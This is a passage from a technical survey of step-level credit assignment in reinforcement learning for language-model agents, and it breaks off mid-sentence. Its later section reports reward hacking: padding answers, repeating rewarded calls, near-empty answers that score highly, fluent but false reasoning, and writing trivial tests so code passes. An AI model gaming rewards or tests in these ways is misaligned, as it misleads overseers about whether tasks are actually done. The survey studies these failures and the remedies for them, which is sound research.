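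This hidden model scores each step relative to the start of the task rather than the state just before it. The correct calculation gets +1/2 instead of +1/3, and the one without tax gets −1/2 instead of −2/3, so both are too high by 1/6. Shifting the score of every action in a state by the same amount doesn't change the average update, but it adds noise.

The equivalence holds only under certain conditions:

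- The beginnings must match token for token. If attempt B words its first call differently, its penalty falls on its own wording, and the rewards for A and D offset it only as far as the model treats the two wordings alike.
- Each token must have the same weight. The original GRPO divides each attempt's contribution by its length, so if B were twice as long as A and D, the shared call would get +0.3 instead of +1/6.
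- Each batch may be used for one update only. In later updates, PPO's clipping can remove the positive terms once the call has become 20% more likely, leaving only B's −0.5.

Sullivan and Koller checked how often attempts overlap while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. With six attempts per group, all but 12 of about 6,700 groups had some hidden step rewards. A group qualifies if two attempts share just one token more than the whole group does. The overlap grew as training progressed and the attempts became more alike. In long agent tasks, where attempts soon diverge, the later steps get only whole-attempt credit.

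The paper also argues that GRPO can wrongly discourage the start of the best attempt. Suppose three of six attempts share a beginning and earn 1, 0 and 0, while the other three earn 0.5 each. The attempts with the shared beginning average 0.33, below the group's average of 0.42, so GRPO discourages that beginning, with triple weight because three attempts contain it. A variant, λ-GRPO, divides each token's weight by the number of attempts that share it. It beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks and reached a higher validation accuracy in less than half the training steps, although the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

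GRPO's credit in this example is correct for the current policy, because that beginning leads to worse results on average. However, the policy may stop choosing that beginning before it learns to continue it well. λ-GRPO reduces this risk by weakening updates to common beginnings, but it no longer follows the gradient of the expected reward. In the fare task, it would give the right call a total of +1/6 and the wrong call −1/2, although the correct totals are equal and opposite.

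### What an experiment or a log can identify

All these methods estimate the effect of a step, and the size of an effect depends on what would have happened instead. Compared with the model's usual behavior at that point, the correct rate call is worth +1/6, but compared with the wrong call it is worth +2/3. Zhang makes the comparison explicit. For a step $a$ and a replacement $a'$ drawn from a stated distribution $q$, the effect is

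$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{attempt with } a) - R(\text{attempt with } a')\big]$$

where both attempts start from the same state and continue under the same rules. If $q$ is the model's own policy, this is the advantage.

Zhang first shows that an experimenter can measure this effect by returning the system to its state before the step, running one branch with $a$ and one with $a'$, and repeating this many times. The average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the effect. Using the same random events in both branches, such as the same replies from a simulated customer, can make the estimate more precise but does not change what it measures.

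The second result concerns logs. Suppose a harness flips a coin and shows the model a line naming one of two exchange-rate services. The model always calls the named service, every attempt succeeds, and the log omits the line. Two explanations fit this log equally well:

| Explanation | Success if the model always called service 1 | Success if it always called service 2 | Effect of choosing service 1 |
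|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 always works; service 2 works only when named | 1 | 1/2 | +1/2 |
| Service 2 always works; service 1 works only when named | 1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |

More data of the same kind would not help, because both explanations predict the same log. Even the sign of the credit remains unknown.

Training records avoid this problem if they contain the exact prompt. Given the prompt, the model's choice depends only on random sampling, so it carries no further information about the hidden state. Comparing different actions after identical prompts therefore gives their average effect over the hidden states, as long as the model sometimes takes each action. GiGPO loses this guarantee when it matches environment states but not prompts, because the earlier steps can influence both the model's choice and the chance of success.

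HCAPO's judgment is further removed from a measurement because it relies on the model's prediction of what would happen, without running the alternative. Such a score can still improve training, as HCAPO's results show, but Zhang argues that it supports a causal claim only after it has been compared with restored branches.

Restoring a state exactly is difficult. Giving a model the same text again may not reproduce its internal state exactly, and neither replaying the text nor saving the internal state restores a database or a web page. Zhang recommends repeating branches that should be identical and measuring how much they differ. If two such branches have 200 completions each, a gap of 15 percentage points in success rate would be at least three standard errors, which suggests that the replay failed to restore something that affects the outcome.

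## Turning step credit into a policy update

The correct credit for fetching the right exchange rate is +1/6, but a language model's parameters set the probabilities of tokens, not of whole calls. The trainer must therefore turn one number per step into a loss over tokens. This requires four choices: how to spread the credit over the tokens, how to measure how far the policy has moved on a step, when to stop moving it further, and how to weight long steps relative to short ones.

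The usual method copies a step's credit onto every token in the step. If the loss sums over tokens, the first update after sampling follows the exact policy gradient for the step, by the chain rule. Later updates on the same batch are harder because the policy has changed since it generated the attempts.

### One ratio for a whole step

Let $z_i$ be the log-ratio of token $i$, the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, and let the step have $L$ tokens. The exact ratio for the step is the product of the token ratios, $\exp(\sum_i z_i)$. GSPO, a 2025 method that treats a whole response as one unit, uses their geometric mean instead, $\exp(\frac{1}{L}\sum_i z_i)$. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) applies the geometric mean to single turns. CAPO, the method of Wang and colleagues (an unrelated method from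 2025 has the same acronym), divides by the square root of the length:

$$w = \exp\Big(\hat{\mu} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{L}}\sum_{i=1}^{L}(z_i - \hat{\mu})\Big)$$

Here $\hat{\mu}$ is the average log-ratio over all tokens in the batch, which the gradient treats as a constant.

The table compares these ratios in two cases. In the first, every token has a log-ratio of 0.01, so each is about 1% more likely than before. In the second, the log-ratios vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the clipping limit $\epsilon$ is 0.005.

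| Ratio | Uniform change, 10 tokens | Uniform change, 1,000 tokens | Outside the limits, 10 tokens | Outside the limits, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1.105 | about 22,000 | 87% | 99% |
| Geometric mean | 1.01 | 1.01 | 11% | almost 0% |
| Square root, without centring | 1.03 | 1.37 | 62% | 62% |
| CAPO | 1.01 | 1.01 | 62% | 62% |

The product of the token ratios grows exponentially with text length. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) proves that if every token's log-ratio lies between −0.01 and 0.01, so does the logarithm of the ratios' geometric mean, regardless of length.

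The geometric mean rarely clips long steps in the second case, although it looks ideal in the first. Random increases and decreases cancel out in an average, so the logarithm of the geometric mean has a standard deviation of 0.0032 for 10 tokens and 0.00032 for 1,000. Many tokens in a long step can therefore change a lot without the ratio reaching the clipping limit. Dividing the sum of the token log-ratios by $\sqrt{L}$ instead keeps the standard deviation at 0.01 for any length, and centring stops a change shared by the whole batch from growing with length.

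This argument assumes that the tokens change independently. In CAPO's training on WebShop, the variance of the summed log-ratios grew as $L^{0.90}$, close to the $L^1$ that independence predicts. Centring removes only the average change. If every token in a step has a log-ratio of 0.02 and the batch average is 0.01, CAPO's ratio is 1.39 for a 1,000-token step and 1.04 for a 10-token step.

Ren and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds for using the exact product. A token's own ratio leaves out changes in the probability of the text before it, and this omission reduces the improvement that the theory can guarantee. Their method, MPO, uses the product for each turn. When they replaced the product with separate token ratios, all 18 scores fell. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research, the score of a 4-billion-parameter model fell from 48.1% to 45.7%.

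In CAPO's experiments, described below, the product instead did worse than token ratios. One possible reason is that the product is harmless while the policy stays close to the one that produced the attempts, but becomes extreme on long steps once the policy has moved away. The two papers also used different tasks and advantages, so the disagreement is unresolved. Neither CAPO's ratio nor the geometric mean is the true probability ratio, so both give up the exact correction for stability.

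### Where to clip

Clipping each token separately can stop the update for only part of a step. Suppose one token in a 40-token call has become 30% more likely, the others haven't changed, and the call has a positive advantage. With a clipping limit of 0.2, token-level PPO drops that token from the update but keeps the other 39. The product of the call's token ratios is 1.3, so clipping the product drops all 40. Their geometric mean is about 1.007, so clipping the mean keeps all 40, including the token that is past the limit.

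Step-level ratios therefore need their own clipping limits. In CAPO's experiments, the limit $\epsilon$ was 0.001 for CAPO and 0.0003 for GSPO. At 0.001, about half of CAPO's ratios were outside the limits, but only about a quarter were clipped, because PPO clips a step only when its ratio has moved in the direction its advantage favours. Limits between 0.0003 and 0.003 gave similar results, while a limit of 0.1 almost eliminated clipping and lowered the ALFWorld score from 92.9% to 83.6%.

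The limit can also vary between steps. *A²TGPO* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each turn raises the model's probability of the correct answer, and widens the limit for turns with an unusually large gain. This added 1.4 points to the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model on four question-answering tests. The method also narrows the limit for turns with a low gain, which restricts how quickly training can discourage a harmful turn.

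### The weight of a long step

If the loss averages over all tokens in a batch, a 400-token step contributes ten times as many terms as a 40-token step. The exact policy gradient also sums all of a step's token gradients, so this isn't necessarily a fault, but a few long steps may dominate a noisy update. Averaging within each step first prevents this, but it weakens the penalty on long bad steps, just as GRPO's division by response length weakens the penalty on long wrong answers.

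The form of the ratio matters here too, because the geometric mean and CAPO's ratio contain their own division by length. Near the old policy, these are the weights on a step's advantage times its summed token gradients:

| Ratio | Loss counts each step once | Loss counts each token once |
|---|---|---|
| Separate token ratios | $1/L$ | 1 |
| Product | 1 | $L$ |
| Geometric mean | $1/L$ | 1 |
| CAPO | $1/\sqrt{L}$ | $\sqrt{L}$ |

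*A²TGPO* combines the geometric mean with a sum over tokens, which gives a weight of 1, the same as in the exact policy gradient. Two methods that both use the geometric mean can therefore treat long steps very differently. CAPO counts each step once, so its weight is $1/\sqrt{L}$. If the token gradients are roughly independent, their sum grows as $\sqrt{L}$, and this weight makes the updates for long and short steps about the same size.

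### CAPO in full

CAPO treats each complete agent response as one step. Like *Turn-PPO*, it uses the critic's estimate at the last token before the response and applies generalized advantage estimation over steps. All tokens in the response then share one advantage, the ratio $w$ given above, and one clipping decision in PPO's objective.

The main experiments used $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 1$. With $\lambda = 1$, a correct rate call in a failed attempt is still penalized by about 1/2, so CAPO's critic provides a good baseline for each step but does not separate the step's credit from what happened later.

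Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using three random seeds. The rewards combined the final result with credit for valid calls, and in the paper-search task they also included the relevance of newly found papers. These are the results for the larger model, in percent:

| Method | HotpotQA | Paper search (F1) | ALFWorld, unseen tasks | WebShop, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
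| PPO | 56.8 | 30.3 | 72.4 | 46.0 |
| GRPO | 56.6 | 29.4 | 74.6 | 44.2 |
| GSPO | 57.1 | 28.9 | 77.6 | 48.8 |
| GiGPO | 58.1 | 30.6 | 79.1 | 50.0 |
| CAPO | 64.1 | 31.8 | 86.6 | 58.2 |

CAPO came first on all nine measures for both models, usually by much more than the variation between seeds. Its default clipping limit also scored best in the sensitivity tests on ALFWorld and WebShop, so its results on those two tasks may be slightly inflated.

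To isolate the ratio, Wang and colleagues kept CAPO's advantages and changed only how they combined the token ratios:

| Ratio | ALFWorld, seen tasks | WebShop, score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate token ratios | 84.3 | 73.8 |
| Product | 74.3 | 68.7 |
| Geometric mean | 89.3 | 75.1 |
| Square root, without centring | 90.7 | 76.2 |
| CAPO | 92.9 | 78.1 |

Using one ratio per step clearly helps as long as the ratio doesn't grow too fast with length. The smaller differences are less certain because ALFWorld has only 140 seen tasks. Centring accounts for three more completed tasks, and the square root for two more than the geometric mean. The product's poor result may also be partly due to the limit, since a limit that suits one ratio is far too tight or loose for another.

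A second ablation on WebShop compared advantages computed over steps with advantages computed over tokens, with $\lambda = 1$ throughout. Without discounting, the step-level version scored 74.8 and the token-level version 73.7. The small difference makes sense because both advantages are then the final return minus a baseline. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the step-level version scored 78.1 and the token-level version 71.9. This discount cuts the final reward to about 8% of its size over the 248 tokens of a typical attempt in the token-level run, but only to about 96% over five steps. Much of the benefit of step-level credit in this experiment therefore comes from discounting by step instead of by token.

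Each training iteration took 190 seconds, slightly less than with PPO. Updating the critic took 101 of those seconds, a step that GRPO skips.

### Dividing a step's credit among its tokens

Copying the credit to every token is right on average, but only some tokens in a step change the chance of success much. For example, if the tokens of the correct rate call have probabilities of 0.96, 0.80 and 0.98, and any other token would lead to the wrong rate, the chance of success is 0.50 before the first token, 0.52 before the second, 0.65 before the third and 0.67 after it. The second token accounts for 0.13 of the total gain of about 0.17.

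Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, estimate both kinds of credit with one critic that has separate outputs for turns and tokens. They combine them as

$$A_{t,i} = A_t^{\text{turn}} + \alpha\big(A_{t,i}^{\text{tok}} - \bar{A}_t^{\text{tok}}\big)$$

where $\bar{A}_t^{\text{tok}}$ is the average token advantage in the turn. Subtracting it means that the token part can redistribute credit but can't change the turn's average.

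VETTA sets $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1 for tokens, so the attempt's result cancels inside the brackets and only the critic's values remain. In the example, with $\alpha = 1$, the three tokens would get +0.22, +0.20 and +0.07. The third correctly gets the least, but the second doesn't stand out from the first, because the method compares the critic's values before each token rather than how much each token changes them.

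On WebShop, a 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 72.8% of tasks with this combination. Using the same critic, it completed 67.4% with token credit alone, 59.8% with turn credit alone and 55.0% with the two simply added together. Each figure comes from a single training run. The choice of $\alpha$ matters as much as the method. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 3 increased the average success rate on WebShop from 59.7% to 73.8% but reduced the rate on ALFWorld from 91.9% to 79.8%.

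VETTA's critic keeps only the first two of the original model's 28 layers. This reduced the time spent on the critic by about 87% on ALFWorld and 91% on WebShop, and success rates were higher than with the full critic. A similar change might remove much of CAPO's overhead.

MPO combines turn and token credit with the same formula but uses a single set of critic values. Removing the token part lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's BrowseComp-Plus score from 48.1% to 41.8%, while doubling it instead lowered the score from 48.1% to 45.1%.

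Token credit has no effect if all the tokens in a step share one ratio in the ordinary way. The gradient then depends only on the step's average credit, however the designer divides it. VETTA avoids this by keeping separate token ratios and clipping. MPO instead gives token $i$ the ratio

$$\tilde{\rho}_i = \rho_i \cdot \mathrm{sg}\Big[\prod_{j \ne i} \rho_j\Big]$$

where $\rho_i$ is the token's own ratio and $\mathrm{sg}$ tells the software to treat what follows as a constant. This has the value of the full product, but its gradient involves only token $i$.

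Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Much, Then Where*, fix a step's credit first and then use hindsight to divide it. In their method, FACTOR, a frozen copy of the model sees the environment's reply and rescores the tokens of the action. Let $\Delta_i$ be the resulting change in a token's log-probability. For a step with credit $A$, each token gets $\omega_i A$, where

$$\omega_i = (1-\eta) + \eta L\,\mathrm{softmax}_i\big(\mathrm{sgn}(A)\,\Delta_i\big)$$

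after limiting $\Delta_i$ to between −3 and 3. The weights are never negative and average 1, so they can't reverse or enlarge the step's credit. If the copy sees the reply "1.10" and raises the second token's probability from 0.80 to 0.98, the weights at $\eta = 0.7$ are 0.95, 1.10 and 0.95.

FACTOR also averages the loss within each action, so that at the old policy an action's term in the loss equals its credit. The size of that term's gradient can still vary with the action's length. FACTOR beat a closely matched baseline, which did not normalise its token weights, by 2.2 points on ALFWorld, 2.4 on WebShop and 4.2 on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. Most of the gain came from better credit for each action. Removing the token allocation lowered scores by about 2 points on WebShop and ScienceWorld but had no effect on ALFWorld. FACTOR needed 3.5 times as many interactions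 with the environment as the baseline.

### Reasoning tokens and action tokens

A simpler rule gives tokens in the action more weight than tokens in the reasoning before it. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that actions made up 3% to 15% of the tokens its models wrote. Its method, ActFocus, multiplies the loss on reasoning tokens by a factor $\alpha$ below 1. If 96 of 100 tokens are reasoning, the four action tokens carry 4% of the weight in an ordinary loss and 29% with $\alpha = 0.1$. ActFocus also gives extra weight to action tokens where a frozen reference model is less certain.

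With PPO, this raised the success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model from 26.2% to 37.5% on Sokoban and from 22.7% to 36.7% on WebShop. The gains over GRPO were larger, averaging 34.6 points, but they were measured at the end of training, when ordinary GRPO had often lost much of its earlier progress.

He, Zhu and colleagues argue that actions carry most of the training signal. On Sokoban, uncertainty in the action tokens correlated at 0.54 with how much the rewards varied between attempts, while uncertainty in the reasoning tokens had almost no correlation. This suggests that uncertainty in the action tokens helps identify tasks with mixed results, but it doesn't show that those tokens caused the results. In attempt B, for example, the model may have decided in its reasoning that the fare needed no tax, then used the calculator to carry out that decision.

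Their own ablation supports keeping some weight on reasoning. The best value of $\alpha$ was 0.1 on Sokoban and 0.3 on WebShop, and training on WebShop eventually collapsed when $\alpha$ was zero. FACTOR compromises differently, giving action tokens the step's credit and reasoning tokens the advantage of the whole attempt.

### Normalising by turn index

Methods without a critic often compare a step's reward with the rewards of other steps in the group. If the comparison includes every turn, a first search may look better than a later one because there was more left to find. *A²TGPO* therefore compares each turn only with turns at the same position in other attempts at the same task. On the four question-answering tests, this raised average accuracy from 44.9% to 46.3%. GRPO without any turn rewards scored 46.0%, so most of the gain came from recovering accuracy lost by comparing all turns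 together.

The comparison becomes less reliable as attempts finish. If only two reach turn 12, dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of +1 and −1, whether their rewards were 0.90 and 0.10 or 0.51 and 0.50. *A²TGPO* gives a turn no credit of its own when only one attempt reaches it, and *TRIP-Bench* (2026) normalises a turn only if at least half the attempts reach it. The attempts still running may also be the ones going badly, so a mediocre turn can receive a positive advantage.

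Turns with the same number may also involve different decisions. If one attempt at the fare task fetches the rate twice, its third turn is the calculation, while attempt A's third turn is the final answer. In *A²TGPO*, the average similarity between contexts at the same turn number fell from 0.86 at the first turn to 0.42 at the fifth.

*MARSHAL* (2025) avoids small groups by first adding up each turn's future rewards, then normalising all the totals together. This also credits a turn for its later effects, but totals from early turns contain more rewards and usually vary more. *A²TGPO* normalises first, adds up the $n$ rewards from the current turn onwards, and divides by $\sqrt{n}$, which keeps the spread roughly constant if the rewards are independent. This added another 0.4 points. When attempts differ greatly in length, a sensible default is to subtract each turn's average but not divide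 by the standard deviation at turns that few attempts reach.

### One training iteration

This pseudocode follows CAPO, with the correction for attempts that the software cuts off:

```
# 1. Collect attempts
pi_old = frozen copy of the policy
for each task in the batch:
    run pi_old until the attempt ends or reaches a limit
    for each step t = 1..T:
        store the state, the step's tokens, their log-probs, reward r[t]

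# 2. Compute one advantage per step
for each attempt:
    for t = 1..T:
        V[t] = critic(state t), read at its last token
    V[T+1] = 0 if the attempt ended, else critic(next state)
    A[T+1] = 0
    for t = T down to 1:
        delta     = r[t] + gamma * V[t+1] - V[t]
        A[t]      = delta + gamma * lambda * A[t+1]
        target[t] = A[t] + V[t]
hold every A[t] and target[t] fixed

# 3. Update the policy and the critic
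for each minibatch of complete steps:
    for each token i that the model wrote in step t:
        z[t,i] = log pi_theta(token i) - stored log-prob
    mu = stop_gradient(mean of z over all these tokens)
    for each step t:
        w[t] = exp(mu + sum_i(z[t,i] - mu) / sqrt(L[t]))
        J[t] = min(w[t] * A[t],
                   clip(w[t], 1-eps, 1+eps) * A[t])
    policy_loss = -mean(J) + kl_weight * KL(pi_theta, reference)
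    critic_loss = mean over steps of (critic(state t) - target[t])^2
    update the policy and the critic
```

CAPO's learning rates were $10^{-6}$ for the policy and $10^{-5}$ for the critic, with a KL weight of 0.001. A programmer can use another method of assigning credit by replacing only the second part. Dividing credit within a step also requires changing the third part, because the tokens in a step share one ratio here.

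These quantities help locate a fault during training:

| Quantity to log | Possible problem |
|---|---|
| Token log-ratios before the first update | Any value other than zero means that the sampling and training software disagree about the probabilities |
| Share of steps outside the limits and share clipped, by step length | A strong trend means that the ratio restricts long and short steps differently |
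| Average advantage, by type of step | A useful type of call with a negative average suggests faulty rewards or normalisation |
| Number of attempts reaching each turn | Late turns may have too few for a comparison |
| Critic's error, measured within attempts | A critic can predict which tasks are easy and still rank steps badly |
| Share of the loss on reasoning and on calls | Long reasoning may be drowning out the calls |
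| Tokens per step and steps per attempt | Sudden growth may come from the length weighting or the step rewards |
| Entropy and distance from the reference model | A sharp change often means that the updates are too large |
| Success rate, separately from step rewards | Step rewards can rise while success stays flat |

Before a long run, a programmer can also test the second part of the code on the four fare attempts, using the exact state values and setting $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$. The advantages for attempt B should be +1/6, −2/3 and 0.

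## How models exploit step rewards, and what limits it

Step rewards can rise while the success rate stays flat, because training increases whatever it measures. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the task better. Any imperfect reward allows it, but step rewards add opportunities, because each attempt contains many scores and the model partly controls how many there are. Four failures are common:

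| Failure | Cause | Visible sign | Remedy tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding with harmless steps | The trainer adds up the scores, and an extra step usually scores above zero | More steps per attempt, with no more successes | Score the attempt by its worst step |
| Repeating a rewarded call | Every valid call earns a bonus | The same call with the same arguments, several times | Credit each required call once |
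| Writing almost nothing | The scorer only marks errors, and an empty answer has none | Answers shrink to a sentence while scores approach the maximum | Check the final answer on some tasks |
| Fluent but false reasoning | The scorer responds to style as well as logic | Scores fall when someone rewords the solution | Rank attempts by correctness first |

Repeated calls are the easiest exploit to prevent, because a program can detect duplicates. Padding, empty answers and fluently worded errors are harder to stop when the scores come from a trained model.

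### Adding up the scores or taking the lowest

Suppose a process reward model scores the three steps of a solution 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, because the third step is wrong. The scores sum to 1.9. If the policy adds ten harmless steps, such as restatements of the question, and each scores 0.9, the solution is still wrong. The sum rises to 10.9, but the lowest score stays at 0.1.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, therefore trained models to raise the lowest score. Researchers already used the lowest step score to choose among finished solutions. Their method, PURE, replaces each score $r_i$ with

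$$r_i^* = \frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(-r_j/T)}\; r_i$$

and then adds up the new scores as usual. With a small temperature $T$, the fraction is close to 1 for the worst step and close to 0 for the others. At the paper's setting of 0.1, the example solution totals 0.1005 before padding and 0.103 after it.

The difference in training was large. With ordinary sums, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at training step 25, even when some of the reward came from checked answers. By step 80, its average score on five benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. In one example, the process reward model scored the opening remarks about how to approach a problem higher than the attempted solution, which contained errors. Summing made the remarks more likely and the solution less likely, so the model learned to discuss problems without solving them.

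Taking the lowest score prevented this early collapse. These are the average accuracies, in percent, on the five benchmarks:

| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Final answers | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Lowest step score | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Lowest step score, plus final answers for a tenth of the problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

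Training on step scores alone worked about as well as training on final answers, and runs that used step scores reached the same accuracy on one benchmark with about 30% as many training steps. Combining the two scored highest for all three models. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the combination's 5-point lead over final answers is fragile because about 4.5 of those points come from AMC23, a competition with 40 problems. The table also reports each run's best checkpoint, so it doesn't show any problems that appeared later in training.

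Using the minimum loses much of the detail in the step scores. Suppose the three steps of attempt B score 0.8 for the correct rate call, −0.6 for the calculation without tax and 0.2 for the final answer. Summing gives returns of 0.4, −0.4 and 0.2, so the correct call gets a positive return and the faulty calculation a negative one. Taking the minimum gives −0.6, −0.6 and 0. The correct call gets the same penalty as the mistake, much as it does under GRPO, and any scores after the mistake are ignored.

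The minimum also penalises attempts that recover from a mistake. If the model requests the rate in the wrong direction, then notices and corrects the request, the attempt still gets the score of the first request, even if the traveller receives the right fare. A single false alarm from the process reward model also lowers the score of the whole attempt. The minimum therefore suits mathematical proofs, where one bad step usually spoils the result, better than searches or debugging sessions, where a good agent makes mistakes and corrects them.

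### Empty answers and fluent errors

When a solution is valued by its lowest step score, adding a step can never raise that value, so the safest solution is a short one that claims nothing. In PURE, Cheng and colleagues found that every run trained on step scores alone eventually produced such solutions. In the run with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy fell sharply at training step 270 while the process score rose. The model had begun to give irrelevant answers such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or no answer at all. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it scores such a step highly without taking into account that nothing follows.

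In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when process scores are the only reward. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, and tracked its accuracy separately. They summarise the result as process scores above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, but their two runs failed in different ways.

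One run used a Qwen process reward model trained to find the first error, and scored each attempt by its lowest-scoring step. Within 100 training steps, the score reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0%. The policy answered every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The process reward model gave that sentence a perfect score because it contains no error.

The other run used a Skywork process reward model trained to estimate the chance of success, and scored each attempt by its last step. The score climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. The policy wrote elaborate but wrong solutions.

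Tiwari and colleagues tested how much of this gain came from style by having the trained model's solutions to AIME 2025 problems reworded without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. The drop of 0.169 is 43% of the 0.395 gain, so at least that share of the gain depended on wording.

The other 57% may not reflect better reasoning, because rewording preserves false statements as well as true ones and accuracy stayed near zero. The process reward model may have given higher scores to certain kinds of wrong content. The policy was also far too weak for these problems and rarely produced a correct solution for training to reinforce. The experiment shows that process scores can rise almost to their maximum without any real progress, but a stronger policy would have had more opportunity to raise them through correct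 reasoning.

### Keeping checked answers in the reward

The best-supported remedy is to include some rewards that do not come from the process reward model. In PURE's combined runs, about 800 of the 8,000 training problems had known answers. These were enough to keep training about as stable as rewarding final answers alone, because an empty answer earns nothing on those problems.

Checking answers doesn't prevent every exploit. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a combined run, the run collapsed at training step 365. Four steps earlier, the model had produced its first long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The answer checker accepted them, so training reinforced the repetition. Giving such solutions a reward of zero did not help much, because the model soon repeated itself in ways the repetition detector missed.

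The way a trainer combines the two rewards also matters. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, rank the attempts in a group by correctness and use the process score only to order attempts with the same result. In a group of $G$ attempts, the one with rank $k$ gets the advantage

$$A = 2 - \frac{4(k-1)}{G-1}$$

Of the four fare attempts, the two correct ones get +2 and +0.67, and the two wrong ones get −0.67 and −2. Attempt B can't score higher than A or D, however fluent its explanation is.

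To see how this holds up under pressure, Pronesti and colleagues trained for three times the normal period and compared it with GRPO on the sum of the two rewards:

| Method | Training | Accuracy | Process score | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, summed rewards | Normal | 76.4% | 0.65 | 410 |
| GRPO, summed rewards | Three times as long | 74.8% | 0.91 | 981 |
| G3PO | Normal | 78.1% | 0.64 | 395 |
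| G3PO | Three times as long | 77.6% | 0.77 | 740 |

GRPO and G3PO both inflated the process score and made answers longer. Accuracy fell by 1.6 points with GRPO and by 0.5 points with G3PO, but the gap between them is small and comes from a single random seed. The paper's explanation, that ranking stops a wrong answer from beating a correct one, is also incomplete. A correct answer adds 1 to the summed reward and the process score adds at most 1, so the sum almost never ranks a wrong answer above a correct one either.

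Ranking by correctness does not prevent exploitation in a group where every attempt fails, because the process score then determines the whole update. Step rewards are most useful in these groups, but nothing there corrects a faulty scorer.

### Repetition without step rewards

Dropping step scores doesn't solve the problem, because training on one reward per attempt has its own failures. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained small agents on a betting game, Sokoban, a walk across a slippery frozen lake, and WebShop, giving each agent a single total reward per attempt. On the first three tasks, the agents usually improved at first and then got worse.

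Early attempts at the betting game contained varied reasoning about which option might pay more, but later ones repeated the same phrases almost word for word. The paper calls this the Echo Trap. Training reinforces whatever wording happened to accompany a reward, so the model produces more of it, and the next round of training has fewer alternatives to compare.

Some measurements gave warning of collapse. On the frozen lake with PPO, the spread of rewards within a group fell sharply at step 40, when performance was nearly at its best, but the average reward did not collapse until step 90. Sudden jumps in gradient size came later, and the agents rarely recovered after them. On Sokoban, the spread gave no warning because it fell together with the average near step 10.

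The main remedy was to train only on the tasks whose attempts differed most in reward. This filter is stricter than DAPO's, which discards only groups with identical rewards. With PPO on the frozen lake, keeping 75% of the attempts delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping half prevented it. GRPO benefited less. The final method kept only 25%, removed the penalty for drifting from the reference model and allowed larger increases in an action's probability.

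Reasoning also became shorter, falling on Sokoban from an average of 307 tokens to about 90 over 200 training steps. Shorter reasoning isn't always a fault, and agents trained without any reasoning did about as well on Sokoban. In some successful attempts, however, the reasoning described a situation that did not exist, which is more worrying. If the reward depends only on the result, these attempts receive the same reward as successful ones with sound reasoning.

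Reasoning can also become repetitive in a way that the usual measurements miss. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found models whose reasoning varied from one attempt to the next but hardly depended on the task. In the fare example, the model might write many different versions of "check the details, then calculate carefully", whether or not the request mentions tax. Entropy stays high because the wording varies. The paper separates the two kinds of variation with a standard identity, where $X$ is the input and $Z$ is the reasoning:

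$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

Entropy measurements track the last term, which is the variety of reasoning for a single input. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much the reasoning depends on the input, and it can fall to zero while that variety stays high.

Estimating how much the reasoning depends on the prompt doesn't require another model. The software computes the probability of each piece of reasoning under every prompt in the batch, then counts how often the true prompt gives the highest probability. With 64 prompts, reasoning that ignored its input would match the true prompt 1.56% of the time. A related measure had a correlation of +0.39 with final performance, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy, which is moderate but strong enough for the measure to serve as a warning.

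*RAGEN-2* traces the problem to tasks whose attempts all earn similar rewards. On these tasks, the reward contributes little to the gradient, while the entropy bonus and the drift penalty keep their full strength and pull the reasoning toward generic text. Selecting tasks with varied rewards helped here too, in planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding.

### Passing no credit back from later steps

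Some exploits take several steps, each of which looks acceptable. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Suppose a judge checks only that the tests are correct, and gives 0.9 to thorough and trivial tests alike. The program then passes 60% of the thorough tests or 100% of the trivial ones. The total reward is 1.5 with thorough tests and 1.9 with trivial ones, so ordinary reinforcement learning teaches the model to write trivial tests.

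MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It removes the incentive by giving the first step no credit for the second. Ordinary training chooses the action with the highest expected return, whereas MONA chooses it by

$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a \big[\, r^I(s_t, a) + r^A(s_t, a) \,\big]$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The discount factor is effectively zero. In the example, both sets of tests get 0.9, so the model gains nothing by making the tests trivial. It can still learn to plan ahead, but only through steps whose value the overseer can predict.

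Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

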